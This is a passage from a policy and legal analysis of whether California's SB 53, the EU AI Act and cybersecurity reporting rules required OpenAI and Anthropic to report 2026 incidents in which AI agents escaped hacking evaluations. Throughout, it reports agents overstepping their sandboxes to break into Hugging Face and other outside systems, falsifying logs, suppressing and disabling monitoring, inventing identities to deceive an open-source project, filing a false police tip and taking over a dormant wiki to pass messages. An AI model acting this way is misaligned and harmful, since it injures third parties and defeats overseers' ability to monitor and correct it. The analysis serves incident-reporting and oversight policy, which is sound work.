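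Snow testified 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report, and METR's findings also appeared in late August. The public evidence most relevant to the deception limb therefore came out after the state had given its answer. A new review might well reach the same conclusion, but it would need to address the falsified logs.

A later disclosure raises the same question outside a test. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, Associated Press, 2026). The exception for evaluations would not apply to ordinary internal work. But the provision requires a model to use deceptive techniques, so the ability to disable monitoring would not be enough by itself, and increased catastrophic risk would still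 be required.

This limb does not cover a model's deception of outsiders. The agent that invented identities in AISI's test was deceiving members of an open-source project, and AISI was not its developer. As far as anyone has reported, the false tip to the Philadelphia police did not mislead Anthropic or its monitors. Anthropic's four breaches caused no known injury, so the limbs that require harm do not cover them either.

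### What a report would have achieved

If the deception limb applied, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering the incident to tell OES. The deadline was 4 August, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to the attack. If a critical safety incident puts anyone in immediate danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency, within 24 hours. A dangerous near miss outside the four limbs is not a critical safety incident, so the 24-hour duty does not apply to it.

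The report is short and gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. By 4 August most of this information was already public, and OES would have learned little from a report on the Hugging Face breach alone. It would have learned much more from a report on the compromise that OpenAI found on 5 July, but none of the three harm limbs comes close to covering that event.

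OES must review developers' reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 gives OES no power to demand a company's records, inspect its test environments or stop a test. In August, 15 state attorneys general could only ask OpenAI to halt the tests that had led to the hack until it could run them responsibly, according to a statement from the Iowa Attorney General (2026).

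The public will probably learn little from these reports. California's public records law does not apply to them, and OES's annual summaries, which start in January 2027, must be anonymous and aggregated. So few companies train models of this size that OES may struggle to describe an unusual incident without revealing which company it involved.

SB 53 has a separate reporting channel for risks inside a company, which seems better suited to the events at OpenAI. A large frontier developer must send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Its published safety framework must also cover these risks, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. The summaries could in principle give officials early warning of a similar problem. But they are confidential, they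 contain only what the company has assessed and chosen to include, and three months is much longer than the few days between the compromise of 5 July and the attack on Hugging Face.

Penalties under SB 53 depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for them. A large developer can incur a penalty for failing to make a required report, breaking its own safety framework, or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. A breach that nobody had to report could therefore still lead to a case if it revealed that the company had ignored its published procedures.

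Bonta's lawsuit relies on more general laws, California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, and seeks court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, according to Xinhua. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, Boone reports. The court may eventually force changes at OpenAI, but the suit was filed four months after the breach and depends heavily on what OpenAI had disclosed or handed over by then.

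### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to SB 53 and inspired by it, according to *Trust but Verify*, a report on the California law by Singer and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it applied to none of the breaches described here. It is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred, and can be fined up to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

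A shorter deadline helps only with events that count as incidents. To the extent that the New York and Illinois laws follow California's definition, a developer that concluded it did not have to report the Hugging Face breach in California would have little reason to conclude otherwise in the other two states.

### Whether the threshold is too high

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In July 2026, Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. By September, when he was running for Congress, he was emphasizing the loss of SB 1047 more, telling Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face breach and that the critics who had called the concerns behind it science fiction were wrong.

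His claim about coverage is plausible. SB 1047 would have required reports of events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. These included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the breach increased that risk, much as it could under SB 53's deception provision. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, which might have found weaknesses in the test environment before an incident.

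Legislators narrowed SB 53 before passing it. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists changes made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators limited certain kinds of critical safety incidents to those that result in harm, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosure requirements. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

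SB 53's reports are very short, and even the 80 or so incidents alleged in Bonta's complaint would not overwhelm a state agency. This weakens the case for reporting only catastrophes or events that come close to one, which is reasonable but rests partly on the burden of sorting and reading reports of minor events.

A better argument for requiring death or injury is that a company can usually establish whether either has occurred, whereas people can disagree about whether a model behaved dangerously. This gives SB 53 some certainty, although the deception limb removes much of it. But a lower threshold, such as a duty to report any unauthorised access to an outsider's systems, would be about as easy to apply, and it would have covered the Hugging Face breach and all four of Anthropic's.

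Supporters of a high reporting threshold can also argue that reports might contain sensitive details about an unrepaired software flaw, a company's defences or an unreleased model. The legislature found that publishing such information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good reason to keep reports secret, as SB 53 already does. It is a much weaker reason not to send them to the state, though each extra report adds to what a leak could expose.

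A catastrophe-only threshold is also a poor fit for SB 53's purpose. According to Singer and colleagues, the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can guide later policy, because governments may entrench bad rules if they regulate too early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. Yet on the state's reading, the law did not require a report on one of the most informative AI safety failures of the year. Hugging Face announced the breach itself, and OpenAI later said it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, KQED reports, but on that reading SB 53 required neither step.

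### What California can change without a new law

Singer and colleagues identify choices California can make while implementing SB 53, including which companies to cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how to triage incident information. One coauthor has since joined OES, so the report may influence how the agency makes these choices.

Within its existing reporting system, OES could explain how it interprets the deception limb, using falsified logs as an example, and state that the exception for evaluations does not cover every hacking test. It could also encourage voluntary reports of events below the threshold and decide in advance which reports need urgent attention. SB 53 also lets OES designate a federal reporting standard at least as strict as its own, which developers may choose to follow instead. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it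 violates SB 53.

Changing which companies the law covers will take longer. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The legislature would have to enact any change. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, and Anthropic's figures on computing have made that question more pressing. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reports.

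Newsom's office has defended SB 53 by saying that it was designed to be updated as threats evolve. The law's annual review covers the definitions that determine who must report, but not the definition of a critical safety incident. OES guidance could clarify the deception limb, but it could not remove the death or injury requirement from the loss-of-control limb. Singer and colleagues accept that California will need to strengthen its system so that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53.

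## The EU AI Act and models under test

The European Union's AI Act has a lower reporting threshold than California's SB 53 and much larger fines. Unlike California's emergency office, the European Commission can also demand documents and inspect models. But the Act mainly regulates products, and it excludes much of the testing companies do before release. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act required OpenAI to report the breach.

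### The duty to report serious incidents

Article 55 of the Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so a Claude model trained with too little compute to meet California's threshold could still fall under the EU's rules. The provider must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.

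The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The breaches of January to July 2026 therefore happened after the duty took effect but before the Commission could fine anyone for neglecting it.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

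- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is a harm threshold, but far lower than California's. One death is enough, and harm to property has no billion-dollar minimum. The causal link can also be fairly loose. The Commission's draft guidance on a parallel duty for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medicine and lending, treats an indirect link as sufficient, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. Under that guidance, a faulty medical analysis would count even if it harmed the patient only through a later clinical decision.

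The Hugging Face breach is still hard to fit into the definition. It caused no known injury, and a platform for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. The remaining grounds are serious harm to property and fundamental rights. Harm to property is arguable when agents take over production machines and copy private code. Claude Opus 4.7's bulk download of user data may fit the fundamental rights ground better, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but only if EU data protection law covered that data.

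### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to comply with the Act. OpenAI signed it in 2025, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). The code's safety and security chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines.

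| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

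The reporting deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report, and only exceptional circumstances excuse a late one. The initial report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model and the company's response. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report, including a root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of resolution.

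OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so a five-day reporting period would have ended on 25 July, ten days before the deadline under SB 53's deception provision. Anthropic had identified its first three breaches by 24 July, so its five days would have ended no later than 29 July, the day before it told the public. But a reporting period that starts when a developer becomes aware of a breach would not have begun during the months when Anthropic had records of its breaches but had not noticed them.

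The legal basis for the five-day deadline is also weak. A cybersecurity breach is not one of the four harms in Article 3(49), and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing reading. A company could therefore argue that a break-in without serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or rights is not a serious incident, so the deadline does not apply. However, signatories must interpret their commitments in light of the Code's aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, which favours reporting. On balance, the five-day deadline looks more like a rule about how fast to report than a separate reason to report.

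Signatories also recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which lowers the legal risk of reporting a doubtful case. Hennis points out that a near miss can require a signatory to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model, although the Act itself never mentions near misses. Near misses may also appear in the final report on a serious incident, as part of a pattern, but they do not need reports of their own. The compromise that OpenAI found on 5 July could have counted as a near miss, in which case the Code would have required OpenAI to consider it internally without necessarily telling the AI Office.

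A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with Article 55, but it can do so in another way. The Code's text, on the Future of Life Institute's site, states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The case against any duty to report the Hugging Face breach has three premises. First, Article 55 binds only providers, and a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model by placing it on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Second, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in the copy published by Springlex (2024), excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Third, Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on a model from the whole Act until somebody places the model on the market or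 puts it into service.

Zhang Ying's Chinese legal commentary for Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), makes this argument from the definitions and describes the gap as a structural flaw in the Act. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European think tank cep, reaches much the same conclusion through Article 2(8), because the model was unreleased and the evaluation internal. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes instead that this breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

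The exclusion is weakest when a company tests a model it already sells, because Article 2(8) covers only activity before release. OpenAI might reply that it never sold the version it was testing, which lacked the public product's classifiers. The Code makes that argument difficult for a signatory, because its definition of a model generally includes versions of the most advanced models with few or no safety mitigations. Removing the classifiers for a test would therefore not turn GPT-5.6 Sol into a different, unreleased model.

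Internal use may also bring a model within the Act. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that a company can put an AI system into service by supplying it to its own staff. Article 2(8) would then exempt only work done before this internal deployment. A hacking test of a model that nobody yet used would be exempt, but the exemption could end once employees relied on the model for everyday work. Pistillo regards the question as open. The argument is harder to apply to a Californian company, because putting a system into service means supplying it for use in the EU. Pistillo suggests that staff in Europe might use the model or its output, which would provide the link to the EU.

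A separate exemption, Article 2(6), covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets it using the EU's chemicals law, which describes scientific research as work under controlled conditions and distinguishes it from research to improve a product. A cyber evaluation that reaches other people's computers hardly takes place under controlled conditions. But the chemicals law is only an analogy, and it does not remove the AI Act's broader exclusion for testing before release.

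### Whether accidental internet access is real-world testing

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. In everyday language, a model that is breaking into a real company is operating in real-world conditions, and the reason for excluding laboratory work largely disappears once the work affects outsiders.

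The legal meaning of real-world testing is narrower. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* describes it as temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval, to gather data and verify conformity with the Act. The detailed procedure in Article 60, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 60 Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions*, applies to high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models. Both the definition and the procedure describe a planned trial. Anthropic believed that its machines were offline and OpenAI meant to keep its agents contained, so neither set out to gather data from real-world use.

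An accidental internet connection is therefore probably not real-world testing. AISI's July evaluation and the task that produced the false police tip come closer because both used the live internet by design, but neither was meant to verify that a product conformed with the Act. If intention is decisive, the rule is awkward, because a developer could lose the exclusion by openly testing on the internet but keep it by leaving a sandbox connected by mistake.

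The Commission might need more than a successful argument about real-world testing. That argument would remove the exclusion in Article 2(8), but the definition of a general-purpose model would still leave out research models that have not reached the market.

### Which models were on the EU market

The exclusion may cover only one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach. The research model, which OpenAI kept for internal use, was never on the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* describes GPT-5.6 Sol as "a released product, available in Europe". It appeared before the Commission's powers began on 2 August, so by that account the model was on the EU market by about the end of July. The breach, however, took place between 8 and 13 July. If OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU only after the breach, the exclusion could cover both models.

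| Model and event | On the EU market at the time? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model, Hugging Face breach | No | Excluded, unless earlier internal use counts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hugging Face breach | By about the end of July; uncertain for 8 to 13 July | Within the Act if OpenAI had already released it in the EU |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI test of 25 to 28 July | Probably | Within the Act, but the harm was probably too slight |
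| Anthropic's research model, break-in at a web application | No | Excluded, unless earlier internal use counts |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January | Probably not | Excluded at the time; later release complicates this |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's own tests | Uncertain | Depends on whether EU release came before the breach |

If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, OpenAI may still have had to report the breach even though the research model played the larger role. The test under the Code is whether a signatory's model led to the incident "directly or indirectly", and the report must describe the whole chain of events. A small contribution by a released model could therefore make the entire breach reportable, whereas the same attack by the research model alone might never be reported to the AI Office. It is odd for the duty to depend on the released model's involvement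 when the unreleased model did most of the damage.

The early version of Opus 4.6 raises a problem of timing, because Anthropic found that breach only in August. If the finished model was on the EU market by then, Anthropic was already the provider of a released model when it learned of the incident, even though the test came before release. Under Recital 25 of the Act, on the Future of Life Institute's site, a system that results from exempt research must still comply with the Act once it reaches the market. The recital does not clearly require a company to retrospectively report what happened during the research. The Code calls for signatories to manage serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release, which favours reporting.

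### What OpenAI reported and what the Commission did

OpenAI's reporting has been uneven. It reported the Hugging Face breach, and also that its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed the wiki filing but would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident, but Regnier's confirmation is more direct evidence. Hennis doubts that OpenAI had to report the incident, because nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and agents' messages on an abandoned site fall far short of serious harm to property.

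OpenAI did not file a formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. In September, independent researchers said that the agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with the company. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly.

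The Commission first responded with public advice. On 31 July, senior officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. More than 30 providers received them, according to Huxiu.

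The focus on the breaches became public in October. On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the Act's panel of scientific advisers that the requests covered security, including whether models ran in environments they could not break out of. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report of 14 October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged those documents insufficient.

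By late November the Commission had also asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was "currently assessing" the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

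Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory would avoid the argument about what counts as a serious incident, because Article 55 separately requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. It is probably the Commission's better route for a model on the market, but it faces the same objection about scope if OpenAI never meant to release the model.

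### Whether the Commission could stop an internal test

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for providers with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine if a provider breaches the rules intentionally or negligently, gives an incomplete or misleading answer to an information request, refuses to give access to a model, or fails to carry out measures that the Commission has requested. A provider fined for conduct in July could object that the Commission did not yet have the power to impose fines, but that objection would not apply to a misleading answer given in October.

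To evaluate a model, the Commission can require access to it and appoint independent experts. Detailed rules for these evaluations, and for proceedings that may lead to a fine, entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure: steps to comply with certain of the Act's obligations, mitigation where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, and the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model from the market.

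None of these powers clearly allows the Commission to halt a test. Ordering a research model's withdrawal from the market would achieve nothing, because the model was never on the market. The power to request mitigation is more promising, since better containment or a pause in testing could reduce a systemic risk. But the Commission would first have to show that the model falls within the Act and that an evaluation justifies its concern. That could easily take longer than the three days between the compromise of 5 July and the agents' escape.

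The Commission has more leverage over companies than over their unreleased models. It could restrict GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU if OpenAI failed to control risks from that model's development, and OpenAI might suspend related tests to avoid losing European customers. This would be indirect pressure rather than an order to suspend, and the restriction would be hard to justify if the danger came only from a different model.

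Signatories of the Code commit to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, so a serious breach could require a company to stop work before release. However, the company makes that judgement first, and the AI Office has limited means of checking it. Only about 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to the headline of Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter had recommended 100.

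## Who must report, to whom and how soon

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act both place the duty to report on the developer, though both have large gaps. Most cybersecurity law places it on the organisation that was attacked. This works reasonably well when a company finds an intruder in its own systems, but badly for a breach during a cyber evaluation, because the developer holds the test records and the victim may not know about the breach.

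### Affected parties, authorities and the public

After a breach, a developer may have to tell affected parties, a public authority and the general public. These three audiences need different information at different times, so a single legal duty covering all of them will probably serve at least one badly.

Affected parties should usually hear first because they need to protect themselves. They need to know which machines and accounts the model reached and which passwords to change, but an explanation of the model's behaviour can wait. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found Hugging Face's credentials among its agents' files, before it was sure that its agents were the attackers.

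Affected parties can be hard to identify or reach. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached only two of the three organisations it had identified. Its model's malicious package had also run on 15 systems, and Anthropic gave technical details to the staff of PyPI, the registry that had hosted the package. An intermediary like this may be the only practical way to warn owners the developer cannot identify. In the Hugging Face case, agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. Modal told OpenAI that its own platform was not compromised. The intrusion was into the customer's application, so notifying Modal alone would not have been enough.

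An authority can compare reports from different companies, warn others and, under some laws, intervene. It can also receive details that would be dangerous to publish. On 6 July, OpenAI privately told the maker of its package server about a flaw. A public notice would have revealed it to anyone who wanted to attack other users of that software.

Public disclosure can therefore often wait until the flaw is repaired, although publicity sometimes helps an investigation. Hugging Face's public statement of 16 July prompted OpenAI to get in touch the next day. When the companies compared evidence on 20 July, Hugging Face had already found the address of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. A confidential report to an authority would have led to the same discovery only if somebody there had passed it on or matched it with a report from OpenAI.

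### When the clock starts

A reporting deadline can run from the incident itself, from the first suspicion of one, from when the company reasonably believes one has occurred, or from when it concludes that the incident is serious. The starting point can matter more than the length of the deadline.

Counting a reporting deadline from the event itself gives a firm date but is unfair to a company that could not have known about the event. This approach works when the company is certain to know, as when the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) gives companies 24 hours to report a ransom payment after making it.

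A reporting deadline that runs from first suspicion gives the earliest warning but also the most false alarms. It is also hard to prove afterwards when somebody first became suspicious, though better monitoring would help. OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity, and those notifications would leave a record.

Starting the reporting deadline when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred allows time for a quick check without requiring the company to understand the cause. CIRCIA uses this standard for cyber incidents. The EU's main cybersecurity directive counts from "becoming aware" of a significant incident, which is a bit vaguer. A company could argue that it became aware only after an initial assessment, while a regulator might argue that it became aware at the first alert.

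If the reporting deadline runs from when the company finds that an incident is serious, the authority receives fewer trivial reports, but the company can postpone the deadline by postponing the finding. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell securities to the public, uses this approach for cyber incidents and tries to limit the delay by requiring the finding "without unreasonable delay". Holland & Knight's *SEC Finalizes Cybersecurity Incident and Governance Disclosure Obligations for Public Companies* (2023) quotes the SEC's view that most companies will be unable to make the finding on the day they discover an incident. The SEC also expected that few disclosures would be due within a week of discovery.

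### The existing cybersecurity rules

CIRCIA became law in March 2022 but still depends on a rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defence agency. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline to finish it. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported that a lapse in government funding had delayed further public meetings until June. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, where it remained on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

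Once the rule takes effect, covered organisations in critical infrastructure will have 72 hours to report substantial incidents. Until then, CISA relies on voluntary reports from nearly everyone outside the federal civilian agencies. The US government counts information technology as critical infrastructure, so the rule may well cover the large AI developers, but that depends on the final text.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), usually called NIS2, is already in force, and member states apply it through national law. It covers organisations in listed sectors, including energy, health and some digital services. Article 23 of the European Union directive sets out the reports in stages:

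- within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, an early warning that indicates, where applicable, whether the company suspects a malicious act or effects across borders;
- within 72 hours of becoming aware, a notification with an initial assessment of severity and impact;
- within one month of that notification, a final report.

According to a summary by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, NIS2 also covers some near misses: events that could cause severe disruption, financial loss or damage to other people but have not yet done so. Companies must also communicate with customers who may be affected by a significant threat, and national authorities can inform the public or require companies to do so.

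For investors' benefit, the SEC (2023) requires companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of finding that it is material, which broadly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Holland & Knight note that the SEC expects companies to file on time even if their information is incomplete, and that they must add what was missing in a later amendment.

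Five trade associations representing banks and securities firms asked the SEC in April 2026 to rescind the rule or narrow it significantly (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). Their letter, published by one of the five (SIFMA, 2026), cites a May 2025 petition, available on the SEC's website, that also seeks to rescind the disclosure requirement.

The electricity grid has the shortest deadlines. Under CIP-008, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), operators of the more important grid control systems must report an incident within one hour of determining that it compromised or disrupted those systems. If they determine that someone attempted an intrusion, they must report it by the end of the next day. Reports go to the federal government and to the industry's own information-sharing centre, so that other operators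 can hear of a threat quickly.

The duty to report attempts dates from 2021. In 2018, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had ordered NERC to broaden the standard because it was concerned that reporting only successful disruptions understated the threat to the grid. Each operator writes its own criteria for what counts as an attempt, since control systems connected to outside networks constantly receive harmless probes. An AI developer would need similar criteria, with an exception for attacks that a test is designed to provoke.

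| Rule | Who reports | When the clock starts | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Covered critical infrastructure organisations | Reasonable belief that a qualifying incident occurred | 72 hours | Final rule under White House review on 10 November 2026 |
| NIS2 | Organisations in listed sectors | Becoming aware of a significant incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report a month after the 72-hour notification | In force |
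| SEC disclosure rule | Companies that file reports with the SEC | Finding that the incident is material | Four business days | Adopted in 2023; trade associations want it rescinded |
| NERC CIP-008 | Operators of important grid control systems | Determining that a compromise or an attempt took place | One hour for a compromise; end of the next day for an attempt | In force |

### The source of the breach and its victim

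All four rules in the table apply to organisations whose own systems were the target. The SEC's announcement refers to incidents that companies "experience". *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes CIRCIA as a duty on companies that "become victims". Placing the duty on the victim is sensible for ordinary crime, because criminals do not report their own attacks.

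The source of an evaluation breach is identifiable and usually law-abiding. If Hugging Face had been subject to CIRCIA in July, it could have reported only an attack by unknown agents. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins. Without Anthropic's call, they would have reported nothing, and a deadline counted from when the victim learns of a breach would never have applied.

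Other fields make the source of an incident responsible for reporting it, whether or not anyone affected has noticed. Aircraft and nuclear plant operators report their own accidents, and under US water pollution law the person in charge of a ship must report an oil spill as soon as they know of it.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe incidents that affect the security of their products, and flaws in them that attackers are already exploiting. A timetable by the law firm Taylor Wessing gives 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notification. A manufacturer must report even if the attack took place on a customer's machines. If OpenAI had found its compromised package server after that date, the server software's maker could have had to report it, provided it sold the product in the EU. The maker would have reported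 a flaw in its software, and the authorities might still have learned little about agents getting out of hacking tests.

OpenAI was both source and victim on 5 July because its agents had taken over one of its own servers, so a victim's duty to report could in principle have applied. CIRCIA excludes good-faith intrusions that a system's owner specifically requested, but OpenAI had not asked its agents to attack that server. It is less clear whether the incident was substantial enough to require a report. OpenAI says the later Hugging Face incident did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products, and it would presumably have said much the same about an outage on a research server.

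Even with a duty to report, the developer at the source of an incident may be tempted to stay silent when the victim has noticed nothing, because reporting could lead to lawsuits and embarrassment. This is a reason to keep the victim's duty to report as well. In July each side had evidence that the other lacked, and an authority that received reports from both might have connected them before 20 July.

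### The July dates under different clocks

OpenAI's records show how much the starting point for a reporting deadline would have mattered. Agents took administrator control of the package server on 26 June. A monitoring alert gave OpenAI its first reason for suspicion on 27 June. Responders found the compromise on 5 July, which is a fair date for reasonable belief. OpenAI connected its agents with the damage at Hugging Face on 20 July, the latest plausible date for concluding that the incident was serious.

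| Clock starts at | 24 hours ends | 72 hours ends | 15 days ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event, 26 June | 27 June | 29 June | 11 July |
| First suspicion, 27 June | 28 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Reasonable belief, 5 July | 6 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| Finding of seriousness, 20 July | 21 July | 23 July | 4 August |

Agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. A 24-hour reporting deadline that started on 20 July would have required a report by 21 July, ten days after the attack began. California's 15-day deadline, counted from the event on 5 July, would have expired on 20 July, a day earlier but still a week after the attack ended.

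The length of the deadline matters most if the clock starts on 5 July, when OpenAI opened its security incident at 19:50 Coordinated Universal Time. A 24-hour deadline would have expired about 28 hours before agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server just after midnight on 8 July. A 72-hour deadline would have expired that evening, almost 20 hours after the agents got out but more than two days before they first extracted information from Hugging Face's production systems.

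OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Under a 72-hour reporting deadline, it could legally have done so before any authority had heard of the compromise. This is a strong argument for requiring a first notice within 24 hours when a barrier around a hacking test fails.

However, OpenAI might not have had to report the 5 July event under any of the rules described here, and it did not yet know of harm to anyone else. A report also does not stop testing by itself. Under NIS2, the authority should respond to an early warning within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, on request, advice. On that timetable, OpenAI would have received an answer by the evening of 7 July, the day it resumed testing. For the answer to make a difference, the official writing it would have had to suspect that the repairs were inadequate, which OpenAI's own responders did not.

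Whether Anthropic would have met a 72-hour deadline for telling affected parties depends on which event started the 72 hours. Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and that day first saw signs that a model might have reached the internet. It identified the three cases on Friday, told the affected organisations on Monday 27 July and published on Thursday 30 July, four business days after identifying the cases. If the 72 hours had started when it identified the cases, they would have ended on Monday, and Anthropic would have met the deadline or come very close. If they had started with Thursday's first signs, the deadline would have passed on Sunday, a day before Anthropic told the organisations.

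It was prompt by most of these measures, but none of them includes the months before the review. For breaches that nobody has noticed, a duty to check old records would help more than a shorter reporting deadline.

### When a contractor builds the sandbox

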